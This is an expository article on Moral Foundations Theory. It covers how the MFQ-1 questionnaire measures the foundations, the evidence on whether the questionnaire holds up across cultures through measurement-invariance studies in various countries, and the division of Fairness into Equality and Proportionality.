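# Cultural bias in Moral Foundations Theory: Equality, Proportionality, Liberty, Honor and the use of the theory in computing

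## Moral Foundations Theory and how it measures morality

Moral Foundations Theory is an attempt in social psychology to explain why moral codes around the world have so much in common and still clash. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and their colleagues hold that people are born prepared to react to a few kinds of social event, such as suffering or cheating, and that every culture builds its own morality on those reactions. They call these kinds of intuition foundations, and for most of the theory's history they listed five: Care, Fairness, Loyalty, Authority and Purity. Psychologists measure the five with a questionnaire. Computer scientists use the same list to label texts and test language models, so a mistake in the list affects their work too.

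The theory describes how people make moral judgments, not how they ought to make them. Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013) insist on this distinction in *Moral Foundations Theory*, a chapter that sets out the whole theory. The psychologist John Jost had objected that calling Loyalty, Authority and Purity "moral" could make jingoism or blind obedience seem respectable, and Graham and colleagues conceded that some of their earlier writing had blurred the distinction.

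### Four claims

Graham and colleagues boil the theory down to four claims and accept that it would have to go if any one of them fell.

The theory's first claim is that morality is partly innate. Its proponents define "innate" as "organized in advance of experience", so what genes initially provide can still change as a person grows up. They illustrate this with an experiment in which young rhesus monkeys with no fear of snakes watched a video of an adult monkey taking fright at either a plastic snake or plastic flowers. The monkeys learned to fear the snake after a single viewing, but did not learn to fear the flowers. Evolution had apparently prepared them to learn one fear and not the other. By analogy, the theory's proponents suspect that children learn vengefulness much more easily than love of one's enemies for a similar reason, though they call this only "likely".

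Culture shapes how the moral foundations develop. A girl in a traditional Hindu household often has to bow to elders, guests and gods, and by adulthood she bows without thinking when she meets a respected politician. A girl in a secular American household gets no such practice and may grow up with little feel for rank. According to the theory, both began with the same Authority foundation. Graham and colleagues compare the foundations to taste: cuisines differ, but all have to please a tongue with the same five kinds of taste receptor. Researchers therefore cannot determine the number of foundations from a single culture, which matters a great deal for the question of cultural bias. Graham and colleagues acknowledge this and ask for evidence from a few dozen societies.

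The third claim is that moral judgment is mostly a quick intuition of approval or disapproval, and that people come up with reasons afterwards. *Intuitive ethics* (Haidt and Joseph, 2004), the essay that launched the theory, describes American college students who heard a story about people eating their dead pet dog. The students admitted to immediate disgust but struggled to justify it, because nothing in their liberal moral vocabulary covered the case.

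The last claim is pluralism, the view that morality has more than one root. Lawrence Kohlberg, who founded modern moral psychology in the 1960s, traced all of morality to justice, and other psychologists trace it all to harm. Graham and colleagues respond with findings that a single root explains poorly. For example, people care a lot about intent when they judge an assault, but much less when they judge incest.

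The table gives the evolutionary problem and the emotions that Graham and colleagues attach to each of the five, with an illustrative violation.

| Foundation | Problem it helped our ancestors solve | A violation | Typical emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting vulnerable children | A child hits a smaller one in the playground | Compassion for the victim, anger at the culprit |
| Fairness | Gaining from cooperation with others | A flatmate eats the shared food and never buys any | Anger, guilt, gratitude |
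| Loyalty | Holding a coalition together | A player leaks the team's tactics to its rivals | Group pride, rage at traitors |
| Authority | Getting on within a hierarchy | A pupil insults a teacher in front of the class | Respect, fear |
| Purity | Avoiding disease | A family eats its dead pet dog | Disgust |

The things that trigger a moral foundation today may not resemble the ones it evolved to respond to. According to the theory, fairness intuitions evolved to detect cheating by partners, but a vending machine that keeps the money and delivers no drink provokes the same anger. Cultures differ partly because they attach the same evolved reactions to different new triggers.

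### What counts as a foundation

Haidt and Joseph drew up the original list of foundations by comparing five works: two on human universals, two on cultural differences and one on the social life of other primates. They counted how many works mentioned each kind of morally charged situation. Suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy appeared in all five. They added purity based on their own research and that of others.

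Critics called the result arbitrary. In reply Graham and colleagues published five criteria in 2013, modelled on those that the psychologist Paul Ekman had drawn up for basic emotions:

1. People commonly apply the concern to third parties. They condemn the act even when it costs them nothing. Gossip is the natural place to look, and if an issue never comes up in gossip, even where people profess to care about it, that is a reason for doubt.
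2. Violations provoke an automatic emotional reaction. A photograph or a single sentence should be enough. When adults share things out unequally among children, the loser's face often shows it within a second.
3. The concern is culturally widespread. It need not be universal, since a culture can suppress a foundation. Hunter-gatherer societies count for extra, because they may live more as our ancestors did. Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies ("WEIRD", for short) are "arguably the worst places to look for moral foundations", because they have narrowed what they treat as moral.
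4. There is evidence of innate preparedness, either from other primates or from children too young for anyone to have taught them. Infants, for example, prefer puppets that help others to puppets that hurt them.
5. An evolutionary model explains the advantage. It should show how the trait helped the individuals who carried it, and preferably it should exist already, so that nobody can invent a story to fit. For Fairness the model is reciprocal altruism, the biologist Robert Trivers's account of how trading favours can pay.

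A proposed foundation must also be distinct from those already on the list. Not all of the original five fully met the criteria. For the fourth criterion, Graham and colleagues could cite evidence on Authority from primates but none from infants, and for Purity they had neither. They reasonably treated these as gaps for future research, but the same allowance could fairly be made for a foundation proposed by other researchers with the same gaps.

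### The questionnaire

Most of the evidence comes from one instrument, the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008), which psychologists now call the MFQ-1 to distinguish it from its 2023 successor. The MFQ-1 has thirty scored items in two parts, and there is also a twenty-item short form. Its standard validation study appeared in 2011.

In the relevance part, people rate how much different considerations matter when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). One of the Authority items is "Whether or not someone showed a lack of respect for authority". In the judgment part, they rate their agreement with statements, also from 0 to 5. One of the Authority statements is "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn." Each part also includes an unscored item to identify people who are not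 paying attention. For example, people who rate being good at math as highly relevant to right and wrong are probably not reading the items.

Each foundation has three items in each part, and the score is the sum of the six answers. Someone who answers 3, 2 and 4 to the Authority relevance items and 5, 1 and 2 to the judgment items gets 17 out of 30. Politically moderate Americans average 16.5 on Authority, 20.2 on Care, 20.5 on Fairness, 16.0 on Loyalty and 12.6 on Purity. Some researchers average the answers instead of adding them, which changes only the scale.

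It is odd to measure quick intuitions with a form that people fill in at leisure. *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009) acknowledges this, describing relevance ratings as "self-theories about moral judgment", which are people's beliefs about how they judge and may differ from how they actually do it.

### Factors, loadings and reliability

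Adding up six answers makes sense only if the six have something in common. To check, psychologists look at which answers rise and fall together across many people. If those who rate one Authority item highly tend to rate the others highly too, a single hidden quantity might explain the pattern. Statisticians call such a quantity a factor, and they model each answer roughly like this:

answer = baseline + loading × factor + noise

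The loading is how strongly an item is related to its factor. On the usual standardized scale, a loading of 0.7 means the factor accounts for about half of the variation in people's answers to that item (0.7 squared is 0.49), and a loading near zero means the item measures something else. In a confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher states beforehand which items belong to which factor and tests how closely that model reproduces the correlations in the data.

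In the 2011 validation, a five-factor model fitted better than models with one or two factors. But Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* that the five-factor model fell substantially short of conventional standards for fit in that study and several later ones. In *Remapping the foundations of morality*, Zakharin and Bates (2021) used data from 11,496 people and found that none of the existing models fitted adequately, but that their own seven-factor model did. It keeps Care and Fairness unchanged, splits Loyalty into loyalty to clan and loyalty to country, splits Purity into purity and sanctity, and narrows Authority to a concern with hierarchy.

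Answers to the questionnaire correlate partly because the questions share a format, not only because of the moral views they measure. In *Measuring Morality*, Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023) analysed answers from 464,229 people and found that their model fit much better when it allowed for the two kinds of item. The number of factors in a questionnaire depends on what its designers chose to ask and how they phrased it, so it cannot by itself show how many moral foundations people have.

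Reliability is a separate matter: how far a score reflects something consistent rather than noise. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of k items whose average correlation with one another is r, its standardized form is

alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Researchers conventionally want an alpha of at least 0.70, which a six-item scale reaches when its items correlate at about 0.28 on average. That is not demanding, and the MFQ-1's alphas are often close to it. In a sample of online workers, *Moral "foundations" as the product of motivated social cognition* reports alphas from 0.68 for Fairness to 0.83 for Purity. A high alpha shows that a scale's items correlate with one another, but not that they measure the intended foundation.

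### Individualizing and binding

Graham, Haidt and Nosek sorted the five foundations into two groups. Care and Fairness are the individualizing foundations, because they protect individuals from harm and unfair treatment. Loyalty, Authority and Purity are the binding foundations, because they tie people into groups, roles and duties. They predicted that liberals build their morality mainly on the individualizing foundations, while conservatives draw on all five more evenly.

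Four studies supported this. In the first, 1,613 adults who had signed up on a research website rated the relevance of fifteen concerns. In the second, people judged moral statements, and in the third, they named the sum of money for which they would do something that violated a foundation. The fourth compared the vocabulary of sermons in liberal and conservative churches. The first study's three-item scales were weak (alpha for Authority was 0.39), so the agreement between such different methods is stronger evidence than any single result. Later studies have replicated the questionnaire finding several times. The finding is easy to overstate, though, because American conservatives on average score only a little lower than liberals on Care and Fairness, and the wide gaps are on the other three foundations. The researchers also did not expect the two groups of foundations to match left and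 right everywhere, since socialists have often put the group first and libertarians prize the individual.

Many researchers now report only the two group scores, which look more reliable. In the sample of online workers, alpha rose to 0.81 for individualizing and 0.89 for binding, partly because longer scales have higher alphas. But for twelve Care and Fairness items to reach 0.81, the Care items must correlate with the Fairness items nearly as strongly as they do with each other, so the questionnaire may not separate the two foundations well.

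### Two different lists of six

The list of foundations has changed more often than people who cite it tend to notice. The 2004 essay had four and mentioned an "ingroup" module in an endnote as the best candidate for a fifth, though later papers usually credit it with five. *When Morality Opposes Justice* (Haidt and Graham, 2007) set out all five and corrected the record in a footnote.

In Econlib's *Haidt Responds* (2010), Haidt explained that the theory was originally meant to make sense of differences between cultures. When he and his colleagues applied it to politics, they saw that they had missed something about liberty and that fairness was more complicated than they had thought. His 2012 book *The Righteous Mind* therefore expanded the five foundations to six, adding Liberty and redefining Fairness as proportionality, meaning that people should get what they have earned. He listed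 the same six in *Of Freedom and Fairness*, an essay in the political journal Democracy.

| Year | Source | The list |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Haidt and Joseph | Suffering, Hierarchy, Reciprocity, Purity |
| 2007 | Haidt and Graham | Harm/care, Fairness/reciprocity, Ingroup/loyalty, Authority/respect, Purity/sanctity |
| 2012 | Haidt, *The Righteous Mind* | Care, Fairness (as proportionality), Liberty, Loyalty, Authority, Sanctity |
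| 2023 | Atari and colleagues | Care, Equality, Proportionality, Loyalty, Authority, Purity |

The 2012 list never became the official one. A year later, Haidt and his co-authors returned to five foundations, with Liberty as a candidate. They did not make equality a separate foundation, because they argued that proportionality already requires equal shares when everyone has contributed equally. By 2023 the team had split Fairness into Equality and Proportionality, but Liberty is still a candidate.

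"Six foundations" can therefore mean a list with Liberty but not Equality, or one with Equality but not Liberty. "Fairness" is almost as ambiguous. In the MFQ-1 it covers rights, justice and equal treatment, and one item is an objection to rich children inheriting money while poor children inherit nothing. No item mentions merit or contribution, which are the focus of Haidt's 2012 version of Fairness. Two findings about Fairness can therefore refer to nearly opposite ideas.

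## The Western samples behind the five foundations, and results elsewhere

Graham, Haidt and their colleagues validated the MFQ-1 in 2011 with visitors to YourMorals.org, a website where people fill in questionnaires about their morality and see their scores. The visitors were self-selected and answered in English. In the main study, 80% were from the United States, 87% were White and 63% were men, and their average education was between a college degree and some graduate school. The psychologists Kathryn Iurino and Gerard Saucier later reported that 94.7% of the participants came from Western industrialized democracies and the other 5.3% from Eastern Europe, Latin America, Africa, the Middle East and Asia.

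The 2011 team also used the site to compare East with West, and found that participants from South, East and Southeast Asia scored higher than Western participants on Loyalty and Purity, but only very slightly higher on the other three foundations. Someone in Malaysia who finds an American academic website and answers its questions in English out of curiosity is probably not a typical Malaysian. Atari and colleagues, a team that includes Haidt and Graham, now acknowledge that these participants were unlikely to represent their regions.

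Psychologists mostly study Westerners. Adetula and colleagues (2026) cite an audit in which 82% of the samples in top psychology journals came from North America and Europe, which have 17% of the world's population. This is a bigger problem for Moral Foundations Theory because it makes claims about what all humans are born with.

The Western samples raise three separate complaints. The first is that the sample was skewed, which is plainly true, but by itself that means only that nobody had properly checked the findings elsewhere. The second is that the questionnaire doesn't work in other cultures. To show that, researchers have to give it to other populations and see whether the items still group together as intended. The third and most serious is that the theory is wrong, because people elsewhere lack some of the five kinds of intuition or have others that the list leaves out. A bad questionnaire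 is weak evidence for this. The theory expects triggers to differ between cultures, so items built on American triggers could fail abroad even if all four of its claims were true. But defenders who discount failures abroad for this reason should also give little weight to successes with the same questionnaire.

### What it takes to compare two countries

Politically moderate Americans average 12.6 out of 30 on Purity. A sample of young adults in Pakistan averaged 18.8. Perhaps Pakistanis do care more about purity, but the scores would also differ if the two groups merely used the questionnaire differently. To tell these apart, psychologists look for measurement invariance, the property that a questionnaire relates to what it measures in the same way in every group. They start from the earlier equation for a single answer, now with its usual technical names:

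x = intercept + loading × trait + error

The trait, or factor, is how strongly the person holds the moral concern. The loading is how much the answer x changes when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept is the expected answer from someone whose trait is zero, and it can differ between countries for reasons unrelated to morality. For example, a German and an American who are equally loyal might answer the Loyalty item "I am proud of my country's history" differently because their countries' histories differ.

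Suppose that people in two countries answer four Purity items on the 0-to-5 scale, and that they care about purity exactly as much, with an average trait of 1 in both places. Every loading is 0.8. In country A every intercept is 2.0, so the average answer to each item is 2.0 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8. In country B two items work in the same way, but in the other two the translator chose wording that makes everybody readier to agree, and the intercepts are 3.2. The average answer to those two is 4.0. (The errors cancel out over many people.)

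| | Items 1 and 2 | Items 3 and 4 | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Country B | 2.8 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

The countries differ by 0.6 points, and none of that gap reflects a difference in values. A researcher who assumed equal intercepts would infer a difference of 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 in the trait. On the usual scale, that is three-quarters of a standard deviation, which psychologists would consider a big cultural difference. A larger sample would not correct this mistake, because it reduces only random error.

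Loadings can also differ. If an item's loading is 0.8 in one country and 0.4 in another, the same increase in concern for purity moves the answer only half as far in the second country. Purity may then look more weakly related to religion or politics there than it is.

Psychologists distinguish three main levels of invariance, each of which includes the ones above it in the table.

| Level | What has to be the same in every group | What researchers can then compare |
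|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | The general structure of the answers |
| Metric | The loadings | How scores relate to other things, such as conservatism |
| Scalar | The intercepts | Average scores |

To test for measurement invariance, researchers fit a model to all the groups at once, then force the loadings to be equal across groups, then the intercepts, and measure how much the fit worsens. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), which equals 1 for a perfect fit and by convention should exceed 0.95. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025) cites a rule that the CFI should drop by no more than 0.01 when researchers add these restrictions.

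### Twenty-seven countries and thirty societies

Iurino and Saucier (2020) applied this procedure to MFQ-1 data from the Survey of World Views, an online survey of students in 33 countries. Its organizers chose the countries so that Western and East Asian ones would not dominate, as they usually do. Iurino and Saucier kept the 27 countries with at least 100 participants who had answered the 20-item short form in an official language of their country, about 8,000 people in all. The short form was a reasonable choice, since Haidt says on the website of his book The Righteous Mind that 20 items is the shortest version he and his colleagues are willing to endorse.

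Iurino and Saucier randomly divided the countries into three sets of nine, each spread across the world's regions. They planned to test the five-factor model in one set, modify it if necessary, and check whether the modified model fit the next set. This guarded against adjusting the model until it happened to fit, which would have been easy with so many countries.

The model failed in all nine countries of the first set: the United States, Argentina, Taiwan, Malaysia, India, Germany, Greece, Kenya and Turkey. In each country, the software estimated a correlation above 1, which is impossible, between at least two of the foundations. Such estimates often mean that the model has separate factors for things that cannot be told apart in people's answers, and Iurino and Saucier concluded that five factors were too many for the data.

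They then ran a test more favorable to the theory, pooling the data from the nine countries and looking for the five factors closest to the 2011 results. Even so, only 10 of the 20 items had their highest loading on the intended foundation. One factor was mostly about love of country and tradition, and another combined agreement with statements about Authority, Purity and Loyalty.

The repaired model, which allowed an item to belong to more than one foundation, ran in six of the nine countries in the second set, but not in Canada, Nepal or Tanzania. Across those six, the CFI was 0.87 without equality restrictions, 0.82 with equal loadings and 0.62 with equal intercepts. The model therefore missed the conventional standard even without restrictions, and it fit far worse with equal intercepts, which are needed to compare averages between countries. In the third set, the repaired model ran only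 in Brazil and Singapore, and a modified version also ran in Ethiopia.

In this study, the original model failed among American and German students too. That suggests a weak questionnaire more than one that works only in the West, although people often cite the study as proof of cultural bias. Iurino and Saucier suggest several reasons for the failure. Everyone saw the items in the same order, which can make answers to neighbouring items more alike. The short form has only two items of each format per foundation, too few to separate the effects of format and foundation. The national samples were small, and the students took part for money, whereas the 2011 participants were curious about their own morals.

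Bad data are not the whole explanation, however, because other questionnaires did better in the same survey. For example, the model for the Social Axioms Survey, which measures people's general beliefs about how the world works, had this kind of problem in only two countries. An international team developed that questionnaire from the start, while Western psychologists wrote the MFQ-1 and exported it later.

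*The Five-Factor Model of the Moral Foundations Theory Is Stable* (Doğruyol, Alper and Yılmaz, 2019) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers tested a short form in 30 societies and found the same five factors in WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures.

Part of the disagreement is about what "stable" means. Doğruyol and colleagues found configural invariance, but they also found that the items' loadings differ between WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures, so full metric invariance did not hold. Comparing averages requires equal intercepts as well as equal loadings. Neither study supports ranking countries by how much they value Purity.

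The two teams probably also used different questions. The 30 societies appear to be those of Many Labs 2, a project in which laboratories around the world repeated well-known psychology experiments. *Testing the Moral Foundations Questionnaire within a Muslim society* (Akhtar, Francis and colleagues, 2023) lists that project among those that used only one of the questionnaire's two 15-item halves. If all the items share one format, differences between formats cannot distort the factors. Iurino and Saucier had both formats and too few items to correct for them. Pooling the samples may also have helped, since a model that fails with data from 300 students may work with data from several thousand people. However, a single "non-WEIRD" group can hide large differences among its members.

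Results from Turkey show how much such choices matter. The short form failed there, as it did in eight other countries, but Yilmaz, Harma and colleagues reported support for the five factors in *Validation of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in Turkey*, to their knowledge the first such test in a mainly Muslim country. Five factors fitted better than two or three, though this does not mean that they fitted well, and alpha was only 0.57 for Fairness and 0.60 for Care. Western samples do not always support the full list either. Harper and Rhodes found only three meaningful clusters among British voters.

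### Black American students and young Pakistanis

Populations within one country can differ too. Don Davis, Kenneth Rice and colleagues (2016) gave the MFQ-1 to 1,183 Black and White undergraduates in the United States, in two samples. The full five-factor model fitted poorly. When they tested each foundation separately, they found metric but not scalar invariance in both samples, so the average scores of Black and White students cannot be compared reliably.

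Metric invariance is enough, however, to compare how the scores relate to politics. The link between conservatism and higher Authority and Purity scores was weaker among Black students than among White students. This is more interesting than another poor fit because it concerns the theory's best-known finding, that conservatives draw on the binding foundations much more than liberals do. According to PsyPost, the researchers had noticed that Black Americans are on average both more religious and more liberal than White Americans, which does not fit easily with that finding. They proposed that liberals and conservatives rank the binding virtues differently, rather than that liberals rely on them less.

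Davis and colleagues found the same pattern in their second sample, where they replaced their single question about conservatism with a four-item measure. The pattern is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one question, such as Black students understanding the word "conservative" differently. Whatever the explanation, the result limits a claim about American politics and doesn't settle whether the five foundations exist.

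The questionnaire's structure did not replicate in Pakistan. Akhtar and colleagues gave all 30 items to 370 people aged 18 to 26 who had lived in Punjab all their lives. Alpha ranged from 0.55 for Loyalty to 0.70 for Care. The weakest Fairness item was the objection to unequal inheritance, which correlated at only 0.25 with the other five combined.

The researchers found that the items grouped almost entirely by format. One group consisted of twelve relevance items and a single judgment item, and another of the remaining 14 judgment items, with three relevance items left over. Both groups included items from all five foundations. People's ratings of how much cruelty matters were therefore more closely related to their ratings of how much disgusting behaviour matters than to their agreement that killing a human being can never be right, even though the cruelty and killing items are both meant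 to measure Care. The twelve relevance items formed a scale with an alpha of 0.89, and twelve of the judgment items formed one with an alpha of 0.88, but the two scales correlated at only 0.29.

Akhtar and colleagues suspected that the judgment statements feel more personal, and that a religious upbringing discourages people from denying good qualities that others expect of them. In support, they found that judgment scores rose with religiosity (a correlation of 0.23), while relevance scores did not (0.03). Their explanation is plausible, but Wormley and colleagues found format effects in a sample of more than 460,000 people, so Pakistan may be an extreme case of a general flaw. The study by Akhtar and colleagues is also small, and its analysis, though labelled confirmatory, was a search for groupings and not a strict test of the five-factor model.

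### Is the theory at fault, or only the questionnaire?

*Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale* reports a study in which 1,496 students answered both instruments in Dutch. The Sacredness Scale asks how much money people would want for violating each foundation. The data supported five factors for the Sacredness Scale but not for the 20-item MFQ-1, partly because Fairness and Purity were very highly correlated in the MFQ-1. Since the same students answered both, the problem in this case was the questionnaire rather than the students' morals. But the students were European, so the result is weak evidence about whether the five foundations would appear in Kenya or Nepal.

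Taylor Davis, Elizabeth O'Neill and colleagues asked which norms people of different religions regard as moral, without using a list of foundations. Mormon and Muslim participants treated their own religious norms as moral, but Jewish participants did not. This supports the theory's general claim that morality covers more than harm and justice and that its scope varies between cultures, but it gives no reason to prefer five foundations to four or eight.

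The evidence against the MFQ-1 is therefore much stronger than the evidence against the theory. But the theory does lose support, because much of the case for exactly these five foundations rested on the questionnaire. To provide strong evidence against the theory, a test would have to measure each foundation with local triggers, perhaps taken from what people gossip about, and still find no sign of one of the foundations.

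### Is invariance the right demand?

In *The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025), published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, Kodai Kusano, Jaime Napier and John Jost argue that strict invariance is rarely appropriate for comparing societies. They trace the requirement to intelligence testing and the selection of students and employees, where a question that favours one ethnic group is unfair and the tester should remove it. A researcher who compares cultures is in a different position because she wants to study the differences between groups.

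Their example is a scale that Jost helped to write, which measures how fair people consider their society. Respondents in 30 countries rated eight statements. In Serbia, Lebanon and Greece, nearly everyone thought the system was unfair, so the answers clustered at one end of the scale. Factor models rely on differences between people, so they fitted badly in countries with strong agreement. A group of countries with more divided opinions, including Britain, the United States and Russia, reached acceptable scalar invariance. Welzel and colleagues, in *Non-invariance*, had earlier argued more generally that when group averages lie far apart on a scale with fixed ends, arithmetic alone produces failures of invariance.

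Kusano and colleagues propose checking country averages against outside facts. Average belief in the system's fairness correlated at 0.60 with the World Bank's indicators of good government. After they adjusted statistically for unequal intercepts and loadings, the spread between countries shrank from 0.70 to 0.14 and the correlation with good government weakened. They think the adjustment removed real differences along with the bias.

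*The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (2025) reports that psychologists rarely test for measurement invariance and that violations are frequent when they do. Discarding every scale that fails the test would therefore eliminate a great deal of research. This is a good objection to discarding scales automatically, but it does little to defend the MFQ-1.

In Pakistan, the five averages lie between 18.8 and 20.4 out of 30, with standard deviations of about 5, so the answers did not cluster at the end of the scale. The problem in Iurino and Saucier's first set also arose within each country, before they compared any averages, including in the United States, where opinions vary.

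Critics of invariance testing also argue that the items in some scales define a total and need not reflect a common cause. Bratt gives the example of alcohol, where researchers can add up people's beer, wine and spirits without expecting beer drinkers to drink more wine. Welzel and colleagues think that many scales of values are like this. Defenders of Moral Foundations Theory cannot easily use this argument, because the theory is that a real psychological disposition lies behind the answers. If Authority is a foundation, people's answers to the Authority items should correlate.

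The proposed alternative is also sensitive to shifts in the intercepts. *The mismeasure of comparability*, a commentary on Kusano and colleagues, describes a simulation modelled on their data. The shifts generally made correlations between countries weaker and less stable, but they inflated the correlations when the bias ran in the same direction as the real differences and suppressed them when it ran the other way. Adjusting for the age and sex of the samples, as Kusano and colleagues had done, does not remove bias in individual items.

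This is a practical worry for the MFQ-1. Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2012) reported that people in regions with more infectious disease endorse group-focused moral concerns more strongly, as a theory that traces Purity to disease avoidance would predict. But if people in those regions also agree more readily with survey statements of any kind, their intercepts would be higher, as in country B above, and the correlation could appear without any moral difference. Researchers also have no equivalent of the World Bank's indicators for how much a nation really cares about purity, so they have less to check their averages against.

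The harm done by unequal intercepts varies from scale to scale. Bratt compared plain averages with adjusted scores for social and political trust, using answers from 546,954 people in 39 European countries, and found them practically indistinguishable. In Kusano and colleagues' data, the raw and adjusted scores correlated at only 0.44. Researchers can't know in advance which case a moral questionnaire will resemble, so they have good reason to test for equal intercepts, even though failing the test does not necessarily make a questionnaire's scores unusable.

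Passing the invariance test is not conclusive either. If the translator in the worked example had made all four items easier to agree with, by 0.6 points each, country B would again have averaged 3.4. This would have looked the same in the statistical model as a real difference in values, so the questionnaire would have passed. Bratt also notes that invariance does not guarantee that a measure means the same thing everywhere. Researchers still have to find out how people in each country understand the questions. Iurino and Saucier recommend that psychologists develop their models through international collaboration from the start. Atari and colleagues partly did this for the MFQ-2, testing new items in 25 populations in the local languages.

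## Dividing Fairness into Equality and Proportionality

Suppose Ana and Ben earn 100 together for clearing a garden, and Ana did 70% of the work. Under Equality, each gets 50, while under Proportionality, Ana gets 70 and Ben gets 30. If they favor different principles, they will disagree about how to divide the money even if they agree on every fact and both care a great deal about fairness.

The MFQ-1's single Fairness score cannot record this disagreement. Ben and Ana can both rate the relevance item "Whether or not some people were treated differently from others" as extremely relevant, Ben because 70 and 30 are different sums, and Ana because an equal split pays her less than Ben for each hour of work.

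Averaging separate scores for the two principles would still hide which one a person favors. On a scale from 1 to 5, Ben might score 5 for Equality and 1 for Proportionality, and Ana the reverse. Both average 3, and so does someone who is lukewarm about both. A single scale with Equality at one end and Proportionality at the other has a different fault, because it places a person who cares strongly about both in the middle, next to a person who cares about neither.

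### Equity theory and its critics

In the 1960s the psychologist J. Stacy Adams built a theory of fairness on proportion alone. According to his equity theory, people compare what they get out of an exchange with what they put in, and they are content when the ratio is the same for everyone:

Ana's outcome / Ana's input = Ben's outcome / Ben's input

If each gets 50, Ana's ratio is 50/70, or about 0.71, and Ben's is 50/30, or about 1.67. If Ana gets 70 and Ben gets 30, both ratios are 1. Adams thought that unequal ratios upset people, through either anger or guilt, so Ben should feel uneasy about the even split too.

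If Ana and Ben had each done half the work, both principles would have given them 50 each. Goudarzi, Badaan and Knowles (2022) argue in *Neoliberalism and the Ideological Construction of Equity Beliefs* that this overlap has made proportionality look more dominant than it is. In many economic experiments, the researchers give the players their money. Nobody has contributed more than anybody else, so an equal split fits either principle.

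They describe a rare exception, an experiment by Alexander Cappelen and colleagues. Players chose how much to invest, luck set their rate of return, and then they decided how to divide the proceeds. Suppose one player invests 200 and ends up with 800, while another invests 100 and gets only 100 back. Of the players, 18.4% let everyone keep what they had earned, which here means 800 and 100. Another 38.1% ignored luck and divided the money in proportion to the investments, which gives 600 and 300. The largest group, 43.5%, divided the money equally, which gives each player 450.

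This is hard to reconcile with the view of some psychologists that people like equal shares only when they think everyone has earned the same. It also shows that proportionality covers more than one rule, because the first two groups both rewarded contribution but disagreed about what counts as a contribution, just as Ana and Ben might disagree about whether to count hours or square metres.

Rai and Fiske (2011), in *Moral Psychology Is Relationship Regulation*, give equality and proportionality equal standing. They argue that people everywhere conduct their relationships using four models, each with its own moral motive.

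| Model of the relationship | Moral motive | What people keep track of |
|---|---|---|
| Communal sharing | Unity | Who belongs to the group |
| Authority ranking | Hierarchy | Who ranks above whom |
| Equality matching | Equality | Differences, so that they can even them out |
| Market pricing | Proportionality | Ratios, such as pay per hour |

Equality in this theory covers more than money. It includes taking turns, tossing a coin, returning a favour in kind and taking revenge. Rai and Fiske illustrate the equality motive with an Egyptian clan that vowed to kill as many members of a rival clan as it had lost.

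Which motive applies depends on the relationship. On this view, Ana and Ben might share things equally as friends but divide them by work done as business partners, so there is no simple answer to how much Ben values Equality in general. Atari and colleagues borrowed their understanding of the two principles largely from this theory, but they measure each principle as a general trait of the person, which fits the theory poorly.

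The psychologists Ronnie Janoff-Bulman and Nate Carnes objected in 2013 that Moral Foundations Theory had no room for equality as a concern about a whole group. Two people who deal with each other can each judge what the other deserves. A voter who thinks that incomes in her country are too far apart cannot know what millions of strangers have contributed, so she is judging the overall pattern. If that is a moral concern, then liberals too have a morality that binds people into groups, and the division between individualizing and binding foundations misdescribes them. *Social Justice and Social Order* (Janoff-Bulman and Carnes, 2016) reports two studies in which liberals and conservatives did not differ in their interpersonal morality, but each side endorsed a group morality of its own, while libertarians had none.

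The theory's developers revised their view of fairness in stages. In 2011 they left open whether equality of opportunity and equality of outcome rest on one foundation, and they allowed that one of their five foundations might really be two. When Haidt based fairness on proportionality in 2012, equality no longer had a foundation of its own. In 2019 Peter Meindl and colleagues reported two separable sets of beliefs about who should get what. Belief in equality was associated with concern for society's well-being, and belief in merit with concern for its power. Atari and colleagues gave this finding as one of their main reasons for dividing fairness into equality and proportionality.

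### Two opposite meanings of "equity"

Another of their reasons for dividing Fairness came from *All Things Being Equal*, by Skurka, Jarman-Miller and colleagues (2019). The team tested two candidate foundations, Proportionality and Equity, on a national sample of American adults, randomly divided into two halves of 1,499 people each. Both candidates proved distinct from the original five foundations.

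Skurka's Equity means supporting people according to where they start, so that everyone ends up equally successful, which is nearly the reverse of Adams's equity. Adams's gives Ana 70, while Skurka's would favour Ben if he had begun with fewer advantages, however little he did in the garden.

The political results make sense only with that definition in mind. The press release *Liberals and conservatives have different views on equity* (2019) reports that each extra point on the Equity scale raised the odds of being a Democrat by 54% to 82%, which would raise an even chance to between 61% and 65%. Each extra point of Proportionality lowered the odds by 31% to 34%, which would reduce an even chance to about 40%. Equity also predicted whether people called themselves liberal or conservative in both halves of the sample, but Proportionality did so in only one, which may be because rewarding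 effort is popular among Americans of all political views.

Graham, Iyer and Meindl, by contrast, report in *The Psychology of Economic Ideology* that conservatives favour equity. They use the word as Adams did, for rewards in proportion to what people put in. The two teams broadly agree about Americans but use the same word for opposite ideas. The newer meaning is common outside psychology. A college textbook, Maricopa Community Colleges' *Social Fairness*, describes efforts to address inequity as removing barriers so that everyone gets equal access and resources. Atari and colleagues dropped the word because of this ambiguity, and treat Proportionality as a synonym for equity in the old sense. Anyone reading older work on the subject has to check which sense the author meant.

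### What the 2023 data show

Atari and colleagues gave their new items to about 200 people in each of 19 countries and found that Equality and Proportionality scores were only weakly related. The average correlation was 0.21, which means that the two scores share about 4% of their variation (0.21 squared). Correlations ranged from −0.04 in Belgium, where the scores were essentially unrelated, to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. These results indicate that Equality and Proportionality are neither opposite ends of one scale, which would make one score fall as the other rose, nor the same thing, which would make the scores rise together.

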